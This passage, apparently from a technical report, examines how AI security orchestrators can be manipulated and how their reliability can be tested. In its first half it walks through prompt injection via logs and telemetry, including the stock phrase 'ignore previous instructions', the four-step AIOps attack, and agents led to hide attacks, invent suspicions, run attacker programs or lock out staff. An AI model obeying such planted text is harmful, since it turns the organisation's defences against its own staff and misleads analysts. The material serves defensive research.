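An attacker may try to make the orchestrator miss an attack, or to make it use its own tools against the organisation, for example by locking out staff. This induced self-harm may not require a break-in.

Suppose an extortionist wants to stop a company from paying salaries. Breaking into the payroll system is hard, and it may be easier to make the payroll staff's accounts look compromised. The extortionist sends sign-in attempts from abroad under their names and fills the free-text fields with traces of a known attack tool. If the orchestrator classifies the accounts as compromised, it tells the identity system to disable them. The identity system carries out the commands because they really do come from the orchestrator.

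The damage depends on the orchestrator's authority. If it can only read data, the extortionist can cause nothing worse than a misleading report. If it recommends actions or waits for approval, the attack works only if an analyst also believes the evidence. If it can disable ordinary accounts without approval, it locks out the payroll staff within seconds, and if it can take any action without approval, it may also take the payroll server offline. Each new permission to act against attackers gives them another action they can try to trigger.

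Hiding an attack depends less on the orchestrator's authority, since even a read-only orchestrator can write a reassuring report. The most important permission in this case is the ability to close alerts without review. The loss is also limited, because the attacker can do no more than they could have done if nobody had seen the alert.

Induced self-harm also undermines the earlier rule that isolating the payment server is worthwhile once the probability of an attack exceeds 40%. That rule depends on the evidence being a sample of what normally happens. An attacker can choose the server because a mistake there does so much damage, then supply evidence until the orchestrator's estimate passes 40%.

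Nakajima demonstrated both aims on an agent connected to Velociraptor, a tool that investigates computers remotely. Text hidden in a scheduled task on a compromised computer made the agent report that it had found no threat. Different text made it call a legitimate browser update suspicious and invent reasons. In a third group of attacks, the agent ran the attacker's programs with Velociraptor's extensive privileges. Giving the agent a more restricted role stopped only the third group, because an agent needs no special privileges to write a wrong report.

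### Poisoning the Watchtower

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted text changes a model's output. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, to label log entries, summarise them and recommend a response. They tested every combination of these three tasks, four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence. Each of the 48 resulting conditions had 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones.

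The planted text was an explicit order to ignore previous instructions, a false claim of authority, an imitation of the log's structure followed by a verdict of "harmless", or an order disguised as encoded data. The undefended model received the entries as plain text. The simplest defence put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. A second defence added a filter for suspicious words to the tags, and a third used the tags but limited the model's output to a few fixed answers.

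Averaged over all tasks and attacks, the success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. But the average includes the open orders and the fake encoding, which almost never worked. An attacker would drop those and use whatever works best, so the highest rate in each group is more informative:

| Defence | Average over all attacks | Best attack on labels | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommendations |
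|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags and word filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Tags and fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

When the model had to choose from a fixed set of answers, attacks on labels succeeded less often on average than with tags alone, but the best attack succeeded twice as often. The increase came from false claims of authority, whose success rate rose from 15% to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that restricting the answer comes too late, because the model has already read the claim and, with few answers to choose from, is swayed by it more often.

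Summaries were the weakest point. Imitating the log's structure spoiled 96% of undefended summaries. In these, the model rarely described the log entry explicitly as harmless. Instead, it left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary. A monitor that looked only for the word "harmless" would have missed nearly all of these summaries. A spoiled summary is worse for an orchestrator than a wrong label, because later steps often see only the summary.

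The study used artificial logs, and the attacker could not retry after seeing a result. The model also could not query tools or issue commands, so the rates don't carry over to an orchestrator. *LogJack*, a benchmark of text planted in cloud logs, tested eight newer models that could execute repairs, and their results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never executed the planted command verbatim, whereas Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials, and still did so in 30% when told not to execute fixes.

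Fixed formats looked much better in tests where Nakajima tried to hide a malicious task from four models, 50 times for each of four wordings of the analyst's request. When the analyst requested structured output, three models were never fooled and the fourth was fooled in 12% of trials. With looser wordings, the attack's success rate reached 100% against one of those three, Qwen3-235B. However, the structured request included a sample answer that marked the computer as suspicious, which the models may have partly copied. Nakajima reports no runs on a clean computer, which would have shown whether they did.

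### Telemetry that suggests the wrong repair

A more realistic attack comes from IT operations, where AI agents diagnose and repair faults. They read telemetry, which means logs, measurements and records of how requests travel through a system. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked such agents from outside, with no password and no prior knowledge of the system. Their program works in four steps:

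1. It explores the public website to find places that accept input.
2. It writes a false diagnosis suited to that website, together with a harmful repair, such as going back to a software version with a known security hole.
3. It sends faulty requests containing this text, so that the system logs the text in its error messages.
4. It causes enough errors to raise an alert. The agent investigates, finds the diagnosis in the logs and adopts the repair.

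The researchers tested this attack on three simulated applications, with two agent designs, two models and three kinds of harmful repair, and ran each combination five times. The agents proposed or carried out the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. The attack succeeded less often against the newer model, GPT-4.1, than against GPT-4o, but still worked 84% of the time. The success rate was lowest, at 82%, on a hotel booking system where the attacker could only insert text into recorded web addresses, because URL encoding garbled the text.

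Keeping a person in the loop may help less than hoped. The agents often added correct details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied. An analyst who checked those details would find them accurate.

Pasquini and colleagues then replaced the tailored text with ten standard prompt injections collected from public sources. They used the application, model and agent that had seemed easiest to attack, and switched off the model's external safeguards. None of the injections worked. In more than half of the runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures. A tester using only the standard list would have reported a 0% attack success rate for a system that the tailored text could usually manipulate.

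The paper also offers a defence, AIOpsShield. Before deploying the agent, the defenders send a unique marker word through every public input and search the telemetry for it to find the places where an outsider can write. While the agent is running, AIOpsShield replaces the text in those places with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused forty errors. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded.

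However, these were the original attacks, which were not designed to get round AIOpsShield. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that AIOpsShield can fail if the search misses an input or if a log entry has no regular structure, and that it does not protect against a malicious tool. They expect their attack to work against AI-run SOCs too, but did not test it on one.

The defence may carry over to a SOC less well than the attack. It works because text from users does little to explain why a server is slow, but in a SOC that text is often the evidence. If the domain in the 03:00 example were replaced by "Domain#7", the orchestrator could still see that no other computer had contacted the domain, but not that its name imitates the company's bank. It also could not recognise a database attack in a web address hidden from it.

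People who have published reactions to the findings seem to have accepted them. Schneier passed them on to his readers in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, and Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite the attack as an example of how outsiders can steer agents.

### Random tests and an opponent who searches

Suppose an orchestrator mishandles one case in 1,000, and all the failures involve one odd form of user name. A test on cases drawn at random from the operational profile would correctly measure a failure rate of 0.1%. But an attacker who discovers the odd form will use it in every attack and always succeed. The random test couldn't show this because the attacker doesn't choose cases at random.

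Even an attacker without any insight can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent one in 1,000 chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A program can send 1,000 web requests in minutes at almost no cost.

Repeated attempts carry some risk for the attacker. Each one leaves a trace, and as the standard injections showed, an agent may recognise a clumsy one and raise the alarm. The attacker also can't see the orchestrator's verdict, but can often infer it. If a stolen password still works an hour later, the orchestrator probably closed the alert. A patient attacker can also buy the same product, or rent the same model, and practise where the target can't see the attempts.

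An attack text that works against one customer may work against every customer with the same model and similar instructions. That would be a common-cause failure produced deliberately. The text can also persist after the log entry that carried it is gone. Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to its memory and recalled them later on other websites. An orchestrator that looks up earlier incidents could similarly save a planted verdict and recall it in later ones.

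Adding known attacks to the random cases improves a test, but the list of attacks goes out of date. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from earlier publications on prompt injection. It predicted that text openly telling the undefended model to ignore its instructions would trick it into giving a harmless label 92% of the time, but the actual figure was 0%. It also underestimated how well attacks that imitate log structure would work against defences. OpenSec's simulated incidents also contain planted text, but they go out of date like any fixed set.

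Laboratories certify firewalls even though opponents search them for flaws, but engineers can usually trace a firewall's flaw to a piece of code and correct it for good. When a vendor trains a model to reject one wording of an attack, other wordings may still work. Pasquini and colleagues consider prompt injection an open problem, particularly against opponents who adapt to the defence.

### Claims that allow for an opponent

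A measured failure rate is still useful for accidents, as in the case of the employee on a business trip. A vendor or customer can make two other kinds of claim about deliberate manipulation.

One possible claim is that the system resists a stated attacker with a stated budget. Common Criteria already grades attackers this way, as having "basic" or "enhanced-basic" potential. For an orchestrator, the claim might be that three experienced testers, in ten working days and 20,000 attempts, failed to get it to disable the account of a person they had chosen in advance. The testers would have known the standing instructions and the defences, and could have sent e-mails and web requests, but would have had no password. Buyers can compare this attacker with the ones they expect to face.

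The details of the test matter because testers who don't know the defences will miss attacks designed to get round them, and testers who use one wording of the analyst's request may miss a weakness that another wording exposes. The claim also gets weaker with time, even if the orchestrator stays the same. Pasquini and colleagues have published their attack program, so an amateur may now be able to do in an afternoon what once took specialists days. The claim doesn't include a probability of a successful attack, since nobody knows how many attackers will try or how hard.

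The other kind of claim is a bound on harm that holds whatever the model outputs. Suppose a policy gate, a set of fixed rules outside the model, lets the orchestrator disable at most five ordinary accounts in any hour and re-enables each one after two hours. An attacker with complete control of the model could then keep at most ten accounts disabled at once. Calculating this bound doesn't require an estimate of how likely the model is to be fooled, because it already assumes the attacker controls the model.

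A bound like this is only as good as the information its fixed rules use. If a rule permits a larger action whenever the log contains an approval, the attacker can write the approval. Shah and Kathrotia report on a study that tested a simple check of where information had come from. A single planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers closed the gap by matching each answer to a query the system had sent, instead of trusting the origin stated in the answer. Using a second model as the checker creates a similar weakness, because that model also reads the attacker's text.

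Limits on commands don't help against hidden attacks, because the orchestrator can hide an attack without issuing a command. The company can limit this risk with a rule that certain alerts always go to a person, however the model classifies them. If the rule covers 200 of the 10,000 alerts a day in the earlier example, planted text can't cause the orchestrator to close any of those 200, but it can still affect the other 9,800. Extending the rule would protect more alerts, but it would also take up more of the analysts' time, which the orchestrator was supposed to save.

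## Calculating reliability and the number of trials a claim needs

A company can estimate how often accidental errors occur by calculating the rate from the error rates of the orchestrator's parts, or by running the whole system on many cases and counting the failures. The calculation takes less work, but it gives the wrong rate if the parts' errors are related in a way nobody has measured.

### A chain of steps

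Suppose the orchestrator handles the 03:00 login in five steps: it reads the alert, queries the identity system, interprets the EDR's answer, reaches a verdict and issues a command. Each step goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and no later step corrects an earlier error. A chain of *n* such steps is right only if every step is right, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It therefore fails with probability

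1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of the orchestrator's five steps fails 1% of the time, the chain fails in 4.9% of cases. At 5% per step, it fails in 22.6%.

The formula overstates the chance of failure when a later step corrects errors. For example, a final check that corrects 80% of the wrong results and never spoils a right one would cut the 22.6% to 4.5%. But the self-reviews that Tsegai and colleagues tested spoiled more verdicts than they corrected, so a company should measure how often a check does each before relying on it.

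The formula is also inaccurate when the errors are dependent. The chain fails in only 5% of cases if one cause, such as a misread time zone, makes all five steps fail together or not at all, but in 25% if the errors never coincide. Shared causes make a chain fail less often because the errors occur in the same cases. When several parts check the same decision, shared causes make failure more likely.

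### Three checkers and a vote

Suppose three language models each read the evidence and decide whether to disable the account, and a simple program carries out the majority's decision. Each model is wrong with probability *p* = 5%. The majority is wrong if exactly two models are wrong, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three are, which has probability *p*³. The sum is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 0.7%. The majority would therefore be wrong about one-seventh as often as a single model, provided that the models fail independently and the program never fails.

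*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. It first separates out failures that come from a shared cause, such as a missing log entry or a misleading prompt. If half of each checker's 5% failure rate comes from a shared cause, all three fail together in 2.5% of cases. In the remaining 97.5%, each checker fails independently with probability (0.05 − 0.025)/(1 − 0.025), or 2.56%, and at least two fail about 0.19% of the time. The vote goes wrong in 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.0019 = 2.7% of cases, almost four times as often as with independent checkers.

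The program that counts the votes can also fail, for instance by treating a missing answer as a "no". If it fails with probability *v*, and the checkers outvote the right answer with probability *Φ*, the whole arrangement fails with probability

*v* + (1 − *v*)*Φ*.

No number of extra checkers can bring this below *v*. For three checkers that are each wrong 5% of the time, the failure rates are:

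| Checkers' failures | Counting never fails | Counting fails 1% of the time | Counting fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| Half from a shared cause | 2.7% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| All from a shared cause | 5.0% | 6.0% | 9.8% |

Voting is better than one checker alone in only four of the nine combinations.

Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sending cases to a person when the checkers disagree, though they did not test this. If the three checkers fail independently, about 14% of cases would go to an analyst. If the analyst were always right, the system would fail only when all three checkers were wrong, or about once in 8,000 cases. But if half of the failures have a shared cause, all three checkers give the same wrong answer in at least 2.5% of cases, so those cases never reach the analyst.

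### Voting in practice

Tunctürk and colleagues tried voting on a chemical safety task in which three models read images of web pages and listed the official hazard statements for a substance. The task resembles an orchestrator's job, although it isn't security work, because a model extracts facts from a document and other software acts on them. The correct answers were known. The researchers submitted nine substances, including acetone and nicotine, ten times each to every model. Three of the 270 calls failed because of server errors.

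| System | Wrong answers | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Majority vote, estimated from the voted answers | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote was much better than the two weaker models but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. Voting would therefore protect a company from choosing a weaker model, but might add nothing if the company already knows which model is best. The researchers recommend comparing a vote with the best single model rather than with the average. They also calculated that if the program counting the votes failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle model.

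The vote gave only one wrong answer, which happened when a server error removed Gemini's answer. The fallback rule then required the other two models to agree, but one of them left out a hazard statement. The calculation did not include this rule. A SOC would need to test the vote with a model missing, since a model could become unavailable during an attack.

The 267 answers covered only nine substances, so the effective sample was much smaller. All seven of Gemini's errors came from one substance, and Qwen failed on three. When the researchers counted each substance once, the estimated ranges widened to 0.4–33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8–40.7% for the calculated vote. These ranges are too wide to distinguish the two.

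The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the models' failures share causes. Gemini and Qwen never failed together, though about three joint failures would be expected if they failed independently. But of the seven substances with several hazard statements, one was difficult for Gemini and three were difficult for Qwen, so there was a 4 in 7 chance that no substance would be difficult for both by chance alone.

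### How many clean trials a claim needs

Testing the whole orchestrator avoids having to know how its parts' errors are related. The expression from the chain, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance that an orchestrator with failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent trials without a failure.

Suppose a company wants to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. An orchestrator with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass *n* trials with probability 0.999ⁿ, and a worse one would pass less often. The company needs enough trials to bring this probability down to 5%:

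*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, so 2,995 trials.

For small failure rates, the number of trials needed is close to 3 divided by the rate. The waiting times below assume 16 containment actions a day, as in Canale's simulation of automatic response.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials without a failure | Time at 16 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 | 299 | 19 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 500 | 1,497 | 94 days |
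| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 187 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5.1 years |

Two of those 16 daily actions were wrongful, so Canale's system would probably fail the test on its first day. A company with only two containment actions a day would need about four years to support the claim of 1 in 1,000.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the "95%" means software worse than the stated bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that this orchestrator has a 95% chance of being good enough. If 100 vendors submitted orchestrators that were all slightly too unreliable, about five would pass.

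A good product can also fail the test. An orchestrator that fails once in 10,000 cases is ten times better than a claim of 1 in 1,000 requires, but it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials.

The company also has to decide what counts as a trial. If every alert counts, a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day collects 2,995 trials in about seven hours. But if only 10 of the 10,000 daily alerts are attacks, a program that closes every alert unread would meet a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 500.

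Wrongful actions and missed attacks therefore need separate claims. Any containment action can serve as a trial for wrongful actions, but a trial for missed attacks requires an attack, and attacks may be scarce. A company that suffers one attack a month would wait almost 25 years for the 299 attacks it needs to show a miss rate below 1%. In practice, most trials for missed attacks will have to use staged or recorded attacks.

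### What one failure does to the count

If the company allows one failure, it needs more trials. An orchestrator with a rate of 1 in 1,000 must now have at most a 5% chance of producing no failure or exactly one:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

This takes 4,742 trials, or 296 days instead of 187. Allowing two failures takes about 6,300 trials, or 13 months.

The company must choose the number of allowed failures before it starts. Suppose it plans for 2,995 clean trials, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 4,742 trials. An orchestrator with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5.0% chance of passing the original test and a 2.6% chance of passing only because of the extension. The total is 7.6%, so the company can claim only about 92% confidence.

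After a failure, a vendor may offer to fix the fault and restart the count at zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe a more cautious rule from earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, which is to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. Their example requires a 99% chance that the next 46 cases all succeed, and treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start. Without a failure, this takes 4,602 trials. One failure roughly doubles the total, to 9,229.

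This caution is needed because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix could make software worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures can show that it has not. This is especially relevant to an orchestrator's standing instructions, since a sentence added to stop one wrongful lockout may change the verdict in many other cases.

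### Trials that count for less than they seem

The calculations above treat trials as independent, but an orchestrator's actions often aren't. *BlueSTAR* describes a test in which a small model received raw event logs during a live attack but could not carry out its commands. It issued 469 commands in eight minutes, and 313 of them were the same mistake, an order to isolate the defender's own machine. Only 18 commands had correct targets. Counting such repetitions as separate trials would be misleading, whether the repeated command was right or wrong.

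With BlueSTAR's fixed detectors in front of the model, the same attack led to four commands. All four were correct, so *BlueSTAR* reports a precision of 100%. Even if the commands were independent, four trials without a failure would only rule out failure rates above 53% at 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker than that because the four commands were two certificate revocations and two account deletions in a single attack.

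One remedy is to count incidents instead of commands. If a typical incident involves four commands, 16 commands a day amount to four trials, and supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 takes about two years instead of 187 days. Even separate incidents may be too similar. If a third of them involve the same conference or the same misconfigured server, that third mostly tests one situation repeatedly.

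When trials may be related, a long record without failures can also lower confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is already 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 cases and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the tests are independent, every test without a failure raises the assessor's confidence. If the assessor has even a little doubt about independence and reasons as cautiously as possible, confidence rises at first and then falls as tests without failures accumulate. A very long run of such tests could also mean that they were all too easy or that failures were going undetected.

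An orchestrator's failures could go undetected if locked-out employees phone their manager instead of the help desk. A few recorded failures would at least show that the test can detect them. Salako and Zhao make an exception for software simple enough that it might contain no faults, such as a nuclear reactor's protection system. They don't expect self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning, to be free of faults, and a language-model orchestrator is no more likely to be.

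#### A changed operational profile

An overall failure rate is an average over different kinds of case, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose 2% of a company's cases involve travelling employees and the orchestrator passes 2,995 trials without a failure. Only about 60 of those trials involved travellers, which is too few to rule out a failure rate of almost 5% for them. While travellers are 2% of cases, a rate that high adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. If the company opens an office abroad and travellers rise to 20% of cases, the same orchestrator could have an overall failure rate of 0.2 × 4.9%, or nearly 1%, even if it never fails on anyone else. That is about ten times the 0.1% in the original claim.

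The company may not know its exact profile, so Tunctürk and colleagues use a range instead of a single figure. If *m* of *M* logged cases are of a certain kind, their method puts that kind's expected share between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*), where *s* sets how much weight to give to ignorance before seeing the log. With *s* = 2, three travellers in 20 cases give a range of 14% to 23%, while 30 in 200 give 15% to 16%. The second range understates the uncertainty because it covers only uncertainty about the starting assumption. A different sample of 200 cases could contain 20 travellers or 40, and the formula doesn't account for later changes such as a new office.

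In their case study, Tunctürk and colleagues had no usage log, so they assumed that 20% of substances would have a single hazard statement. Letting that share vary from 5% to 35% widened the range for the calculated vote from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty came from the limited tests of the models, so they concluded that further testing would be more useful than a better usage log. A SOC whose orchestrator is much worse on rare cases might benefit more from a better usage log.

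#### A model update midway

If the vendor replaces the language model after 1,500 clean trials, the company can't simply add the next 1,495 to them. The new model's trials alone support a claim of about 1 failure in 500. If the vendor changes the model every month, a company that runs 16 trials a day collects about 480 per version. Even if none fails, the company can never claim better than about 1 failure in 160 from its own live data.

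The vendor could combine data from all its customers. With 2,000 customers at 16 actions a day each, it would collect 2,995 trials in a little over two hours, long before the next update. However, the result would apply to the average customer. A company whose staff travel much more than average would still need to know how the orchestrator performs on travellers. The vendor would also need reliable reports of wrongful actions from 2,000 help desks. Like all the counts here, the combined figure covers only accidents.

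### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced an extreme form of this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years with a single test copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

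Butler and Finelli examined two ways to shorten the testing time and rejected both. The first is to find and fix faults, measure how quickly the software improves, and extrapolate. They applied this to published data on six programs. Later faults are rarer and so take longer to find. Finding the last fault that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

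The second is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, the vote fails about three times in a trillion. But testers can't show that the versions are independent enough without measuring how often they fail together, and that takes as long as testing the vote. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. A tester who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate over 300 times lower than the true one.

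Experiments had already given reason to doubt that failures are independent. In one cited by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it. The same could easily apply to three language models trained on overlapping text and given the same logs.

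Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely a system with a clean record is to keep running without failure. For an observer with no prior belief about the failure rate, a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for a further time *t* without failing. After 187 clean days, an orchestrator would have a 50% chance of another 187 clean days and a 34% chance of a clean year. A 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would require observing a billion failure-free hours first.

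According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but another states that demonstrating very high reliability this way is extremely difficult.

Most containment actions don't need aviation-grade reliability. A company may accept one wrongful lockout in 1,000 actions, and it can test that in about half a year. But some mistakes, such as locking out every administrator at once, are far more serious. A vendor with 2,000 customers, each receiving 16 commands a day, issues about 12 million commands a year. To claim that fewer than one command a year causes such a lockout, the vendor would need about 35 million commands without one, or three years of operation at every customer without an update. Testing can't establish this before release, so the claim would have to rely on fixed rules that make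 the lockout impossible.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still considered their earlier argument valid, but objected to readers who credited them with a universal limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 cases. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Faster computers have also made much longer simulated tests possible, so the main doubt now is often whether the test equipment and the answer key are right. To test an orchestrator, a computer might replay 29,956 recorded cases in a few days. But if the answer key were wrong in 1 case in 10,000, it would contain about three errors, and each could mask a real failure or create a false one.

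### Using evidence from before the test

Littlewood and Strigini allowed an exception for assessors who start with strong, well-founded beliefs about the system. An assessor may have design reviews, results from an earlier version or the vendor's record with similar products. Standard Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but the assessor must first assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could justify such detailed beliefs.

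Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Salako and Zhao review, the assessor states a single belief, namely a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target *ε*. The method then considers every set of probabilities that fits this belief and uses the least favourable one. If no test fails, the worst case is that a good system only just meets *ε*, while a bad one is only just above the required bound *b* and so is as hard as possible to detect. After *n* clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the rate meets the bound is at least

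*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

Suppose the target *ε* is 1 failure in 10,000 and the required bound *b* is 1 in 1,000. Reaching 95% confidence then takes:

| Confidence in the target before testing | Clean trials | Time at 16 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 | 204 days |
| 75% | 2,050 | 128 days |
| 90% | 830 | 52 days |

Good prior evidence could therefore cut the test from 187 days to 52. The resulting 95% is easier to use than the classical figure because it is the probability that this particular orchestrator is good enough. But an assessor who began with 95% confidence would need no trials, so a vendor has an incentive to argue for a high starting figure.

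It is hard to justify 90% from a vendor's track record alone. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects, and nothing else is known, the probability of success in the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Two successes give 75%, and eight give 90%. Here a success would be an orchestrator whose true failure rate is at most one in 10,000 cases, and showing this could take almost 30,000 clean trials for each product. The new product must also resemble the old ones, but an orchestrator with a new language model may have little in common with its predecessor. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure this resemblance.

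One failure during the test can remove the benefit. In the least favourable case that fits the assessor's belief, a good system would now have to be perfect. The failure rules out a perfect system, so the guaranteed confidence drops to zero, however many clean trials follow. To avoid this, the assessor must also justify a lower limit on the failure rate, which is at least plausible for a language model. With a lower limit of 1 in 100,000 and a starting confidence of 75%, a test with one failure needs about 6,500 trials (13 months at 16 a day) instead of 2,050.

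When prior evidence is weak, the conservative method requires more trials than ordinary statistics. The example that needed 4,602 clean trials assumed that every failure rate was equally likely. Salako and Muhammad replaced that assumption with a partial description of it, which specified only a 0.01% chance that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. The conservative method then required 46,861 clean trials, about ten times as many.

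## Test methods, from replayed incidents to live operation

A long run of trials without a failure is useful only if the trials resemble the work the orchestrator will do. Methods that produce thousands of cases quickly tend to leave out the consequences of the orchestrator's actions. Live trials include those consequences but produce few cases, so a company will need more than one method.

### Replaying past incidents

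In a replay, testers save the alert and logs from a past incident and feed them to the orchestrator as if the incident were happening now. A stand-in program replaces the tools and answers each query from the saved logs. For the 03:00 login, it would return the month of sign-ins, then the unfamiliar program on the laptop, then the firewall's records. The testers compare the verdict with what the company eventually found. Replays are easy to run and repeat, so testers can try two versions of the standing instructions on the same 1,000 incidents, or run one incident 20 times to see how often the answer changes.

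The stand-in has to hold back everything recorded after the point being replayed. If the case file contains a note from 09:00 that the employee was travelling, the orchestrator can copy the answer. The stand-in also needs more logs than the analysts looked at that night, because the orchestrator may ask about something they didn't check.

Replaying incidents with the wrong data can produce meaningless scores without triggering an error. Elastic benchmarks models on two sets of tasks that need different alert data. The answer key for one set is correct only if the data contains certain threats and no others, while the other set needs an extra intrusion added. To guard against mix-ups, Elastic's test program prints the number of alerts and waits for a person's approval before it queries a model.

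The central weakness of replay is that the orchestrator's commands change nothing. Suppose a thief was behind the login, and the orchestrator orders the identity system to disable the account at 03:05. In the recording the thief is still reading e-mail at 03:20, because nobody disabled the account that night. An orchestrator that checks whether its commands worked will treat this one as failed and may try something more drastic. The testers also can't find out whether the thief would have switched to a second stolen account, or whether the lockout would have stopped an overnight payroll run that used the same account.

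Human responses during the original incident also distort the test. If an analyst isolated the laptop at 03:40, the attack in the recording stops at 03:40 whatever the orchestrator does, so an orchestrator that waits looks harmless. Testers can score the verdict and the first containment command, but little that follows.

Some benchmarks avoid the problem by not testing actions. In *SecRespond* (2026), agents examine read-only disk snapshots of computers compromised in ten staged intrusions, then write forensic reports and plans for repairing the damage. The benchmark can show whether a plan addresses what the attacker did, but not whether carrying it out would break anything.

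### Simulated networks and the CAGE challenges

A simulator models the computers, the users and the attacker, and updates all of them after each command. If the defender isolates a laptop, the attacker loses access to it and its user can't work. Testers can see the consequences of each command, but only those that the programmers built in.

Much of the research on autonomous defence uses CybORG, a simulator that can also run scenarios on real virtual machines. TTCP, an international defence research programme, based its CAGE challenges, a series of competitions, on CybORG. The first challenge ran from August 2021 to February 2022. According to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026), the fourth, CAGE 4, is the most demanding. In it, a team of defenders protects a company-like network for 500 steps against a scripted attacker. The team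 loses points when simulated users can't work or when the attacker disrupts a service, so scores are negative and the best are close to zero.

Most competitors trained their defenders with reinforcement learning. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, tried language models instead. A team run by GPT-4o-mini averaged −2,547 points, compared with −493 for a team based on KEEP, one of the best entries in the competition. The language-model team also took about 104 times as long.

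These scores are weak evidence about current models, because GPT-4o-mini is small and old and each scenario ran only twice. The prompt didn't explain the scoring, because the researchers wanted the models to behave as they would on a real network. The scoring may also be a poor measure of security, since it mostly rewards keeping services available. Against one attacker, the language models scored worse than no defence, and Castro and colleagues believe the score didn't reflect how secure the network was.

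The prompt also left out "sleep", the action a defender uses to wait. In CAGE 4, restoring a computer takes five steps. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that if a defender receives another command during that time, the simulator discards it without an error and records "sleep". If the discarded command was another restore, the team still loses a point for it. Language models that weren't told they could wait probably lost many commands this way.

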